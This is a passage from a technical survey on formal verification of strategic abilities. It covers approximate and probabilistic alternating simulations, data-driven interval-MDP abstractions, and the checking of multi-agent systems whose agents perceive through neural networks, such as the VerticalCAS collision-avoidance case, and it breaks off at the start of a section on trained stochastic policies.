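| 0.2 s | 5,602 | true | false | false | 17 to 27 min |
| 0.1 s | 11,210 | no result | no result | no result | over 4 hours |

Checking a model with five times as many states takes more than 200 times as long, so these models need abstraction at sizes where ordinary ATL is easy to check. Lengthening the time step, a natural abstraction, does not preserve the answers. For α = 0.5, the result changes from true to false between the first two rows. For a second property, that the rocket is in a good state whenever its engine is off, the answers at α = 0.5 are true, false, true and false from the longest step to the shortest.

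Checking a version without probabilities took about a tenth of a second for 11,210 states, and the result was that the rocket can always finish in a good state. This looks like the false ability of the robot at the door in the third section. A strategy that worked on every outcome would also succeed with probability 1 in the probabilistic models, but there the rocket cannot guarantee success with a probability of even 0.9. The version without probabilities apparently treats outcomes that are up to chance as the rocket's choices.

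### Why exact matching is brittle

In practice, probabilistic alternating simulation can almost never justify a model like the rocket's, because the weight function has to match every probability exactly. If the engineers saw a transition in 500 of 1,000 recorded cases, the model gives it probability 0.5. But if the true probability is 0.501 and nobody can influence the result, the weights cannot add up on both sides, and the relation fails.

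The same happens at the gate if the open gate sticks one time in a thousand. With their shared coin, the robots can then guarantee getting through with probability 0.4995 instead of 0.5. The model with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 no longer fits, because the robots have no mixed action that reaches "through" with probability 1/2 against every choice of agent 3. We cannot see from the failed relation that the guarantee has dropped by only 0.0005.

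A more cautious model, with probability 0.49 for "through", would still work here, because the robots can match it exactly by occasionally disagreeing on purpose. This requires the coalition to have an action that lowers its probability of success, and a system driven by chance alone has no such action.

Ignoring small differences would not be safe either. Suppose that in a model, a robot stays safe in each step with probability 1, while the true probability is 0.999. The two systems are nearly the same over one step, but the probability that the real robot has stayed safe for 1,000 steps is only about 0.37, and in the long run it is certain to fail. A relation that tolerates error therefore has to account for how the error grows with the number of steps.

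## Approximate relations and abstractions built from data

Control engineers had to handle inexact matching early because their systems have real-valued states, such as temperature or speed, that a finite model cannot match exactly. They relaxed alternating simulation to require only that related states have similar outputs.

In their systems, the coalition is a single controller, which chooses control inputs such as a heater's power. Its opponent is the disturbance, such as the weather. The disturbance has no goals, but the controller must succeed whatever the disturbance does, so the mathematics is the same as for a two-player game.

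### Alternating simulation with an error ε

Pola and Tabuada (2007), in *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems*, combined alternating bisimulation with a tolerance for error. Give every state an output, such as a temperature, and fix a distance between outputs. A relation H between the states of M and C is an ε-approximate alternating simulation from M to C if every pair (s, s′) in H meets two conditions:

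1. The outputs of s and s′ differ by at most ε.
2. For every control input a at s, there is a control input a′ at s′ such that, for every disturbance b′ at s′, there is a disturbance b at s for which the two next states are again in H.

Only the first condition differs from the exact relation, which required equal labels. Pola and Tabuada require the second condition in both directions. *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2010) uses the one-way version, which is enough to transfer a controller from M to C.

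An example by Pola and Tabuada shows why the order of choices still matters. A number x between 0 and 2 changes at the rate −2x + 2uv, where the controller chooses u between 1 and 2 and the disturbance chooses v between 0.4 and 1. (The printed equation has uv instead of 2uv, but the results only fit 2uv.) The abstract model has three states, with outputs 0, 1 and 2, and ε is 0.6. Starting from x = 0, the controller wants to reach a state related to output 1 or 2 after one unit of time. These are the values of x it can reach with constant inputs:

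| Control input | Disturbance v = 1 | Disturbance v = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| u = 1 | 0.865 | 0.346 |
| u = 2 | 1.73 | 0.692 |

The values related to output 1 or 2 start at 0.4, so u = 1 fails if v is 0.4. But the model and the system are still approximately bisimilar in the ordinary sense, which ignores who makes which choice. The ordinary relation matches the abstract step from output 0 to output 1 with u = 1 and v = 1, as if the controller could choose the disturbance v. The alternating version requires a control input that works for every v, such as u = 2.

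### When errors stay small

A grid model rounds the state at every step, so one might expect the errors to add up. They do not if the system is incrementally stable, meaning that any two runs with the same inputs approach each other. Suppose each step multiplies an existing difference by λ < 1 and rounding adds at most r. A difference of at most ε then stays within ε if

λε + r ≤ ε, or equivalently ε ≥ r/(1 − λ).

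In the example, λ is e⁻², or about 0.135. Rounding x to a whole number adds at most 0.5, and approximating the inputs adds 0.01, so any ε of at least 0.59 works.

Pola and Tabuada prove that every incrementally stable system with a closed and bounded set of inputs has such a model for every ε > 0, if the time step is suitable. The model has countably many states. They also show that an unstable system may have no such model with countably many states. If x grows at a rate equal to x, the runs from any two different starting values move apart without limit. Since there are more real numbers than abstract states, two starting values must share an abstract state, and eventually no output is within ε of both runs.

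A one-way relation avoids this problem. In *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* (2010), an abstract input can lead to every grid point within a certain distance of the computed next state. The distance allows for rounding and for how far nearby states can drift apart in one time step. The disturbance, acting as the opponent, chooses among these points, so the error in each step gives the opponent more choices. As before, a one-way relation can prove that a suitable controller exists, but it can't prove that none exists.

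Another option is to let ε depend on the state. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) considers a number that doubles at every step. If the number can take any value from 1 upwards, no fixed ε works, but an error of up to a third of the abstract value does. On the interval from 1 to 16, a fixed error of 0.5 requires 32 abstract states. If the permitted error grows from 0.5 at 1 to 3 at 13, eight states are enough. These systems have neither a controller nor a disturbance, so the result concerns only the size of the models.

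### Using an abstract controller

As in the exact case, we use an abstract controller on the real system by following an imaginary play of the model and applying the matching concrete inputs. The outputs of the two plays can differ by up to ε at every step, so we tighten the property before checking it in the model. If a room should stay between 20.5 and 21 degrees and ε is 0.16, the abstract temperature must stay between 20.66 and 20.84 degrees. We also enlarge obstacles by ε on every side. If the target range is narrower than 2ε, tightening leaves it empty, and the model is too coarse to prove anything about this target. To refute a property with a two-way relation, we loosen the property by ε. If no abstract controller achieves the looser property, no concrete controller achieves the original one.

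The matching input may depend on the exact concrete state, as it did for the robots' move "go". The concrete controller may therefore need full state information even if the abstract one needs only the current grid cell. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) shows that this drawback is intrinsic to alternating simulation and its approximate versions. It proposes a stricter relation that uses the same input in both systems, so a sensor that reports only the cell is enough.

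### A probability δ of losing the relation

Random noise is often unbounded, and then no ε covers every case. Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate (2016), in *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations*, therefore add a second error, δ. They relax the lifting we used to extend a relation to distributions for exact probabilistic simulation. The weights must still add up to the two distributions, but a total weight of up to δ may lie on pairs outside the relation.

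In an (ε, δ)-approximate simulation, related states have outputs within ε of each other, and every abstract input has a matching concrete input, possibly random, for which the relaxed lifting relates the distributions over next states. Haesaert and colleagues consider a single controller with no opponent. *Automata-based Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Systems* (2021) uses such relations between stochastic games, where the controller faces both an opponent and noise.

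We now have a useful model of the gate that sticks one time in a thousand. With a shared coin, the robots get through with probability 0.4995, compared with 0.5 in the model. We put weight 0.4995 on the pair of "through" states, 0.5 on the pair of "jam" states, and the remaining 0.0005 on a mismatched pair, so the relation holds with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0005. Because the robots make only one attempt, the guarantee drops by at most 0.0005.

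Over many steps, the loss grows. Suppose a controller makes the tightened property true in the model with probability at least p, and the two systems start in related states. We can imagine running them together and drawing each pair of next states according to the weights. Each step preserves the relation with probability at least 1 − δ, so it survives T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵀ. The real run has the original property if the abstract run has the tightened one and the relation survives. The probability that at least one of these fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. The real probability is therefore at least

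p − (1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ) ≥ p − Tδ.

For p = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, this gives:

| Steps T | p − Tδ | p − (1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.895 |
| 1,000 | −0.01 | 0.358 |

At 1,000 steps, the simple bound shows only that the probability is at least −0.01, which is true of any probability. The sharper bound is still positive at 1,000 steps, but it also becomes uninformative after about 4,600. To guarantee a probability of at least 0.9 over 1,000 steps with the simple bound, δ would have to be at most 0.00009.

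In general, we cannot improve the sharper bound without knowing more than p, δ and T. For the robot from the end of the previous section, which the model wrongly represents as perfectly safe, p is 1 and δ is 0.001. The bound for 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, which is exactly the robot's chance of staying safe.

For other systems the bound is far too pessimistic, because a controller can often recover after losing the relation. Haesaert and colleagues tested this on a model of two heated rooms, with a target range of 20.5 to 21 degrees. Their abstract model leaves out the noise and the changes in outdoor temperature. A larger ε allows a smaller δ, and they chose ε = 0.16 and δ = 0.073. In a simulation of 200 steps, the error exceeded ε only four times, although δ would have allowed for about 15. Each time, the controller reset the abstract state and continued. But with this δ, the guaranteed probability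 of never losing the relation falls below one half after ten steps, so the evidence that the controller works for 200 steps comes mainly from the simulation.

A metric between games also measures how much two systems differ. It assigns each pair of states a distance from 0 to 1. For any goal, the probabilities that a coalition can guarantee from the two states differ by at most this distance. For goals without a time limit, our robot is at distance 1 from one that is always safe, because our robot is certain to fail eventually. A discounted metric gives less weight to later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the distance d satisfies d = 0.99 · (0.001 + 0.999d), so d is about 0.09.

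### Putting the error into the model

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes two ways to account for an abstraction error. One is to tighten the requirement, as above. The other is to include the error in the model as additional uncertainty, commonly by using an interval Markov decision process (interval MDP).

An interval MDP has finitely many states and actions, with a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability instead of an exact value. Whenever the controller acts, an adversary picks a distribution that respects the bounds, and the adversary may pick a different one next time. The distributions the adversary can choose from form the ambiguity set. Ambiguity sets can also be defined in other ways, such as all distributions within a given distance of an estimate.

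A checker can again work backwards from the goal. At each step, the adversary first gives every next state its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the states that are worst for the controller, up to each state's maximum.

In the earlier example, engineers saw a transition in 500 of 1,000 recorded cases. Instead of setting its probability to 0.5, they can use the interval from 0.47 to 0.53, which contains the true value with about 95% confidence. If the true probability is 0.501, the adversary can choose that value, so there is no mismatch and no δ to subtract at every step.

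Long horizons can still be a problem, but the loss now depends on the property. If a robot's probability of staying safe at each step is between 0.998 and 1, the guaranteed probability of 1,000 safe steps is only 0.135. An uncertain transition may matter much less when the robot has to reach a goal, for example if it can try again.

### Estimating the intervals from samples

If a system's equations are unknown, we can estimate the intervals from observed transitions, each consisting of a state, an input and the next state. But each abstract state stands for a whole region of concrete states, and the samples cover only some of them. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) assume known Lipschitz bounds, which limit how much the next state can change when the current state or input changes. For each region and action, their method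 works as follows.

1. Collect the samples that start in the region and use an input belonging to the action.
2. Around each observed next state, draw a box large enough to contain the next states of all points in the region under the same noise. The Lipschitz bounds determine its size.
3. For each target region, count the boxes that lie entirely inside it and the boxes that at least touch it.
4. Turn the first count into a lower bound on the transition probability and the second into an upper bound, using a standard confidence interval for proportions.

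The two counts resemble must- and may-transitions. If a box lies inside the target, every state in the region would have landed there, and if a box touches the target, some state might have.

All the bounds must hold together, and the smallest benchmark of Nazeri and colleagues has about 12 million of them. To keep the overall error probability at β = 0.05, each bound can have only about a four-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. With 1,000 samples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, then gives a margin of about 0.10, compared with 0.04 if only one bound had to hold. With 25,000 samples, the 0.10 margin falls to 0.02.

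With confidence 1 − β, every controller succeeds in the real system with at least the probability computed in the model. The confidence level accounts for the chance of collecting an unrepresentative dataset, and the computed probability describes how often runs of the system succeed. Because the guarantee holds for all controllers at once, engineers can use the same data to choose the best one.

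### How much data it takes

Nazeri and colleagues use a factored model, which stores separate intervals for each coordinate of the next state. This requires the noise in different coordinates to be independent. With n dimensions and κ cells along each, an ordinary interval MDP needs 2κ²ⁿ numbers per action and a factored one needs 2nκⁿ⁺¹. For four dimensions and 30 cells along each, the factored model needs 6,750 times fewer numbers. The saving in their experiments was only about 24-fold, because both programs skip transitions that need no storage.

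The table gives the probability of reaching a goal, certified with 95% confidence, for three sample sizes per region and action. The last column is for an ordinary interval MDP.

| System | Dimensions | Regions | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples | 25,000 samples | Unfactored, 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a line | 2 | 2,601 | 91.8% | 98.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 40,000 | 49.4% | 81.3% | 90.8% | 89.3% |
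| Car in a valley | 2 | 250,000 | 9.4% | 62.6% | 90.2% | 88.8% |
| Steered vehicle | 3 | 125,000 | 26.8% | 76.0% | 92.2% | 86.1% |
| Robot in a plane | 4 | 810,000 | 50.2% | 78.8% | 86.8% | out of memory |

The robot has nine actions, so its last certificate is based on about 182 billion simulated transitions. A physical robot making one transition per second would need almost 5,800 years to produce that many. For now, the method is therefore better suited to systems with a fast, accurate simulator than to learning from a machine in operation.

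The estimated upper bounds are also never zero, because a transition that does not occur in the data could still be possible. This makes some guarantees trivial. For example, the adversary can give the robot a small chance of leaving the safe area at every step, so the certified probability of staying there forever is 0.

The Lipschitz bounds are a further assumption, and the guarantee can be false if they are too small. Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, estimate them from the data too. In d dimensions, their method's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)), where n is the amount of data, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data in two dimensions and 128 times in four. The result is asymptotic, so it gives no guarantee for a particular dataset.

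Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions*, avoid probabilities by assuming a known noise range and Lipschitz bound. For each region and input, they compute which regions the system might enter and which it is certain to enter eventually if the controller keeps repeating the input in that region. The result is a game on a finite graph in which the environment picks the next region but cannot avoid the certain ones forever. If the controller wins the game, it achieves the goal in the real system with probability 1, and no confidence level is necessary.

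New data can only make these estimates more precise, so a region from which the controller wins stays winning. Sağlam and colleagues use this to update the solution instead of recomputing it from scratch. In their experiment, a robot moving in two dimensions must keep returning to a goal while avoiding obstacles. When data arrived from five rooms one after another, each update took 12 to 19 seconds, while solving the game from scratch took 79 to 173 seconds.

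### Abstracting the parts separately

All these methods divide the state space into a grid, which quickly becomes too large as dimensions are added. If each room's temperature is divided into ten cells, a building with 14 rooms has 10¹⁴ joint states, but 14 separate one-room models that treat the neighbouring temperatures as inputs have only 140 states in total.

Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, give conditions under which approximate alternating bisimulations for the parts of a system combine into one for the whole. They tested the method on rings of 6 to 14 rooms. A single model of the whole building failed beyond ten rooms, while separate models of the parts still worked.

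The method needs a form of incremental stability. Unlike the (ε, δ) relation, it measures error by bounding the expected value of the distance between the noisy system and a noise-free version, or of a power of that distance. Earlier methods for combining stochastic abstractions typically gave only a one-way relation. The rooms are parts of one control problem and have no separate goals.

### Samples of what other agents did

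Nazeri, Sağlam, Zhang, Saharsh and their colleagues study control against noise or gaps in a model, not systems with several strategic agents. We could treat a coalition as the controller if its members see the whole state and share any randomness they need. Its opponents are harder to model this way, because they can change their behaviour after we have collected the data.

Estimates from recorded play assume that future rounds will follow the same distribution, but a strategic agent can change its behaviour. In the gate game where agent 3 and the robots choose simultaneously, suppose agent 3 opened the left gate in 990 of 1,000 recorded rounds. If we treat its choice as noise, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the left gate opens with a probability of at least 0.98. The robots then seem able to guarantee getting through with that probability by always picking left. But agent 3 can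 open the right gate in every future round, and robots using this strategy would then jam every time.

To find out what the robots can enforce, we have to model agent 3's choice as an action and leave it open. We can still use the data for anything that no agent controls, such as how often the open gate sticks. If it stuck in one of the 1,000 rounds, the probability of sticking is below 0.005 with 95% confidence. With a shared coin, the robots can then guarantee getting through with probability at least 0.497.

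## Agents with neural networks inside the model

We know a trained neural network's weights, so we can write the function it computes into the model exactly, without the samples we need to estimate how often a gate sticks. This is useful for agents that perceive the world through a network but choose their actions by explicit rules, such as a car that classifies camera images with a neural network and steers with conventional software.

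### Neural interpreted systems

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, define a model for such agents. A neural interpreted system consists of several agents and an environment. The environment's state is a list of real numbers, such as positions and speeds, so there can be infinitely many states. Each agent has

- a local state, made up of a private state and a percept;
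- a finite set of actions;
- an observation function, computed by a neural network, which maps the agent's local state and the environment's state to a new percept;
- a protocol, which gives the non-empty set of actions allowed in each local state;
- a transition function, which updates the private state after everyone has acted.

In each round, the agents and the environment choose allowed actions, the private states and the environment change, and each agent's network then computes a new percept.

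Coalition properties concern only the choices that the protocol leaves open. Suppose the robots in the gate game see the gate through a camera, and a network turns the image into the percept "left open" or "right open". The robots do not choose the percept, because training has already fixed what the network outputs. If the protocol allows both "left" and "right" whatever the percept, the robots still have a strategy to choose. If it requires each robot to walk to the gate it perceives as open, each has only one action and so no strategy to choose.

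Every function in the model must be piecewise linear, meaning that we can divide its inputs into finitely many regions and the function is linear on each. Feed-forward networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z), meet this requirement.

### Bounded ATL\*

Akintunde and colleagues check formulas of a logic they call bounded ATL\*:

φ ::= p | φ ∨ φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xᵏ φ | AXᵏ φ.

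⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xᵏ φ means that A can make φ true after exactly k steps. Its dual, AXᵏ φ, means that A cannot prevent φ from being true after k steps. We can build a step-limited "until" from these operators. The logic has no negation, but a checker can negate a formula by swapping each operator for its dual and negating the propositions.

Despite its name, the logic is closer to ATL than to ATL\*. Akintunde and colleagues prove that ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xᵏ φ is equivalent to φ preceded by k copies of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X, so the checker can handle one step at a time.

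### Why the number of steps needs a limit

Without a limit, the problem is undecidable. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) proves this even for a single agent that never has a choice and a formula that says only that the system eventually reaches a certain kind of state.

The proof turns a Turing machine into such a system. One real number stores the tape to the left of the machine's head in its digits, nearest cell first, and another stores the tape to the right. Suppose the left number is 0.21, the head reads 1, and the right number is 0.12. If the machine writes 2 and moves right, then

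- the left number becomes (2 + 0.21)/10 = 0.221;
- the head reads 1, the first digit of the right number;
- the right number becomes 10 · 0.12 − 1 = 0.2.

A small ReLU network can extract the first digit, and the rest is linear arithmetic. The system reaches an accepting state if and only if the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts. The argument relies on numbers with unlimited digits. The problem is decidable when the number of steps is fixed.

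### From a ReLU to linear constraints

Akintunde and colleagues translate the question for k steps into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here we only need to know whether the constraints have a solution.

Take one ReLU, x = max(0, z), and suppose we know that z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u positive. We add a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

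x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ uδ, x ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

The constraints force x = z and z ≥ 0 if δ is 1, and x = 0 and z ≤ 0 if δ is 0. Each value of δ corresponds to one of the ReLU's two linear pieces.

Suppose a robot measures a brightness v between 0 and 1 at the right gate, computes x = max(0, 2v − 1), and gets the percept "right open" if x is at least 0.5. When the gate is shut, v is at most 0.6. Can the robot wrongly perceive it as open? Here z is 2v − 1, l is −1 and u is 1, so the constraints are

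x ≥ 0, x ≥ 2v − 1, x ≤ δ, x ≤ 2v − δ, x ≥ 0.5, v ≤ 0.6.

If δ is 0, x would have to be both 0 and at least 0.5. If δ is 1, x equals 2v − 1, which is at most 0.2, still below 0.5. There is no solution, so the mistake is impossible. If a shut gate could have a brightness of up to 0.8, then v = 0.8, x = 0.6 and δ = 1 would be a solution and an example of the mistake.

A network with n ReLUs needs n such variables, so a solver may have to consider up to 2ⁿ combinations. Tight bounds l and u can reduce this number, because a ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no case distinction.

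### From one step to k steps

The tool checks a formula by searching for an initial state where the formula is false. For ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X safe in a game with two agents, this is a state where agent 2 can reply to every action of agent 1 in a way that leads to an unsafe state. The program therefore contains one next state for each action of agent 1, and 0-or-1 variables that select agent 2's replies. For more steps, the same construction is repeated from each next state. If agent 1 always has two actions, the program for five steps contains 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 later states, with constraints for the agents' networks at each.

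Another version creates a separate program for every combination of replies. A computer can solve these programs in parallel and stop as soon as one has a solution. If each agent always has two actions, there are 4 programs for one step, 64 for two, 16,384 for three and more than a billion for four.

Deciding whether a mixed-integer program has a solution is in NP, but these programs can be exponentially larger than the description of the system and the formula. Finding a counterexample is therefore in NEXPTIME, so verification is in coNEXPTIME. It is also PSPACE-hard. The same bounds hold for a single neural agent and a step-limited version of CTL. It is not known whether a formula that fails always has a counterexample whose numbers have short descriptions. If it does, verification is PSPACE-complete.

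### Two aircraft on a collision course

Akintunde and colleagues tested their tool, VENMAS, on VerticalCAS, a prototype system that helps pilots avoid collisions. Every second, VerticalCAS gives the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". It uses nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has seven hidden layers of 45 ReLUs. Its four inputs are the relative altitude, the climb rates of the two aircraft, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. Its nine outputs score the possible advisories.

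In earlier models, only one aircraft had the system, and the other, the intruder, flew level. Here both have it, and each pilot has up to two accelerations to choose from. If the relative altitude is h and the aircraft's climb rates are c₁ and c₂, then after one second with accelerations a₁ and a₂ it is

h − (c₁ − c₂) − (a₁ − a₂)/2.

At first, aircraft 1 descends and the intruder climbs, both at 5 feet per second, with 25 seconds left until they lose horizontal separation. A state is safe if their altitudes differ by more than 100 feet. The table gives the time needed to decide ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Xᵏ safe with a single program. Each column covers all starting altitude differences within 2 feet of the given value, which is positive if the intruder is higher.

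| Steps k | −30 feet | 10 feet | 50 feet | 90 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s | 0.05 s | 0.04 s |
| 2 | 0.53 s | 4.2 s | 0.16 s | 0.16 s |
| 3 | 303 s | 994 s | 0.67 s | 0.85 s |
| 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.2 s | 3.4 s |
| 5 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 9.6 s | 9.2 s |

Separate programs did better at −30 feet, where solving them one after another took 59 seconds for three steps, but they never completed more than three steps within an hour. Akintunde and colleagues suspect that a solver can rule out a single program with tight bounds faster than many separate ones, but that separate programs are better when one of them quickly yields a solution.

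The formula covers only the first five steps of the encounter. At that point, 20 seconds remain until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and a safe distance then does not guarantee one later. The correctness proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while the tool uses floating-point numbers and accepts constraint violations of up to one millionth.

### Strategies that use more than the percept

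The percepts in these systems limit what the agents see but not what their strategies can depend on, so strategies do not have to be uniform. A strategy maps each local state to a set of allowed actions. At each step the agent may pick any action from that set, and its choice can depend on the whole state of the system. An agent can therefore use a strategy that allows every action and choose among them with full information.

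In the example of the gate in the dark, each robot has one local state for an open gate and can use the strategy {left, right} there. Both robots then pick left if the left gate is open and right if the right gate is open, so ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X² through is true at "start", although the robots cannot carry out this plan. The result would be the same with a perfect camera as with a broken one that always produced the same percept, as long as the protocol allowed both actions.

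In the aircraft example, a pilot's local state contains only the climb rate and the last advisory. Even if ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X³ safe is true, the right acceleration may depend on the exact relative altitude and the intruder's climb rate, which the pilot's local state doesn't include. In that case, the proof shows that a suitable acceleration exists at each step, but not that the pilot can tell which one it is.

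Refutations are more reliable, because a coalition that cannot make the aircraft safe with full information cannot do so with less. A proof of 2Xᵏ safe, which states that the intruder cannot prevent safety, is reliable for the same reason. Akintunde and colleagues also checked this formula.

Requiring uniform strategies would be difficult here because the method treats one step at a time, and uniform strategies can't be handled that way, as we saw in the example of the gate in the dark.

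### Any number of identical agents

The systems so far have had a fixed number of agents. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, consider systems with any number of copies of one agent, such as a swarm of robots. They ask whether a property holds for every number of agents, or for every number above some threshold.

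The abstraction applies to systems in which what happens to an agent depends only on its own state and action, the environment, and which actions occurred in the round, not on who performed them or how many agents did. If a formula concerns m agents, the abstraction keeps these m and replaces all the others with a single "zero-one agent". This agent records only whether each local state contains at least one of the replaced agents. When it moves, the replaced agents in each occupied local state can together perform any non-empty set of the actions allowed there.

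The abstract model simulates every concrete system with at least m + 1 agents, in the ordinary sense that ignores who makes which choice. Conversely, for any limit on the number of steps, some sufficiently large concrete system simulates the abstract model up to that limit. Larger concrete systems also simulate smaller ones. Two procedures follow from this:

- If a property should hold on all runs, we check the abstract model and the concrete system with exactly m agents. If it holds in both, it holds for every number of agents from m upwards.
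- If a property should hold on some run, we find the smallest concrete system that simulates the abstract model for the required number of steps. If the property holds there, it holds in all larger systems too.

The experiment uses a guarding game. Every agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. Guarding the colony costs 2 points, and resting restores 1. If nobody guards, everyone loses 3. An agent with no points dies. A network with two hidden layers of four ReLUs determines from an agent's health whether the agent volunteers. Volunteers can then guard or rest, and all others must rest. Kouvaros and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning in games with four agents.

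The tool checked whether two given agents can both be alive after k steps on some run. For two steps, a colony of two is enough. For three, four or five steps, the property fails with two agents but holds for every colony of three or more. We can see why by letting three agents take turns, assuming that agents with at least 3 points volunteer.

| Step | Guard | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
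| start | | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | agent 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | agent 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | agent 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | agent 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | agent 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

After step 5, the health points are the same as after step 2, so the rotation can continue. With only two agents, each has 2 points after two steps, and whichever guards next dies.

The slowest check needed for this result took 133 seconds. Checking six agents directly worked for up to three steps but gave no result for four or five steps. The stronger property that the agents survive on all runs already fails after one step, because all the volunteers may rest.

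The formulas in this work are about runs rather than coalitions, so "two agents survive on some run" means that they survive if everyone cooperates. In a colony of three, for example, agents 1 and 2 are both alive after three steps on some run, but the coalition {1,2} cannot enforce this. If agent 3 always rests, agents 1 and 2 have to do all the guarding, as in a colony of two, and one of them is dead after three steps. Kouvaros and colleagues leave strategic properties for future work, and ordinary simulation would not be enough for them.

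### Dividing a continuous space into regions

*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) adds probabilities. In its games, two agents with opposing goals share an environment with continuous states. Each agent has finitely many private states, which can change at random, and a neural network classifier that outputs one of finitely many percepts.

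Such a classifier divides the continuous space into finitely many regions, each with a single percept. For a ReLU network, the boundaries are straight, so every region is a polytope, a shape defined by finitely many linear inequalities. But two points in the same region can lead to different regions after the same actions, so the percepts alone do not define a finite game.

Yan and colleagues therefore split the regions further while they compute the value of the game. The value is the best expected reward that agent 1 can guarantee, where a reward after t steps is multiplied by βᵗ for some β below 1. The estimate starts at 0 everywhere, and each iteration has three steps.

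1. Split the regions until, for each joint action, all points in a region lead to points with the same current estimate.
2. Pick one point in each region and solve the one-round game there, with a linear program like the ones we used for finite games.
3. Use the result as the new estimate for the whole region.

One point is enough because the one-round game is the same everywhere in the region. Unlike the grids for unknown or noisy systems, this division causes no approximation error. It works only if the rewards are constant on each of finitely many regions and the movements allow the splitting in the first step.

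Discounting also avoids the problem with the stopping rule in the snowball fight. If two successive estimates differ by at most ε everywhere, the newer one is within βε/(1 − β) of the true value.

The case study has two vehicles in a square with sides of length 4. One tries to park, and the other tries to crash into it. The classifier divides the square into 16 cells, and the vehicles move half a cell per step, so the splitting cuts each cell into quarters. This gives 64 positions for each vehicle and 4,096 regions for each choice of parking spot. With β = 0.6, the algorithm converged after 46 iterations, in a little over an hour.

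This hour-long run used a simple classifier whose boundaries are the grid lines. Yan and colleagues also show the regions for a ReLU network with ten hidden neurons, and these have irregular shapes, so the run is weak evidence about how well the method works with trained networks.

Strategies can again depend on the full state. The percept tells an agent only which cell each vehicle is in, but the computed strategy prescribes moves for individual quarters of cells. In one position where a crash is unavoidable, the vehicle takes a detour because discounting reduces the penalty for a later crash.

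### One starting state at a time

A checker can avoid encoding the networks if it starts from a single state. It runs each network on the current numbers, tries all actions, and continues from the resulting states. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) does this for the two aircraft. The method works for any kind of network, but each result applies only to the exact starting state, whereas the mixed-integer program covered a range of altitudes.

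Their version gives each pilot one of four levels of trust in the advisories. The level changes at random, with probabilities that depend on whether the pilot follows the advisories. For encounters that begin two, three and four seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the largest models had 251, 3,174 and 36,639 states respectively. Building the last one took 25 minutes, and finding strategies for it took less than half a minute. The number of states grows about twelvefold with each second, so starting from a single state does not allow long horizons either.

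Yan and colleagues look for equilibria, in which neither pilot can gain by changing strategy alone. The aircraft reach a safe distance sooner with equilibrium strategies than with strategies designed for an adversarial intruder. This difference illustrates the gap between worst-case guarantees and likely behaviour described in the first section. The result depends on the intruder also wanting to avoid a collision, so it does not show that one pilot can enforce safety.

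### Networks with memory

The networks discussed so far compute each percept from the current state and a small local state. Recurrent networks also carry information from one step to the next. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) improves the mixed-integer method for agents controlled by such networks and adds an algorithm for properties without a step limit. The algorithm is sound but cannot settle every case, because the general problem is undecidable.

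*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends verification to systems of several agents with feed-forward networks, recurrent networks or state-space models, which, like recurrent networks, have memory. Its method can check any formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), with or without a step limit. An LTL formula describes a single run, and a system satisfies it if all its runs do. The method allows more kinds of network and longer horizons than bounded ATL\* verification, but LTL cannot express that one coalition has an ability that another lacks.

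## What a certificate says about trained, stochastic policies

A proof of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ shows that the members of A have a joint strategy that enforces φ, but not that they follow one. An agent that uses a neural network only for perception may still have several actions open to it. Many trained agents also use a network to pick the action, so they follow one particular policy, usually with some randomness and some mistakes.

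### Ability and behaviour

For a coalition A and a goal φ, we therefore have to keep three questions apart.

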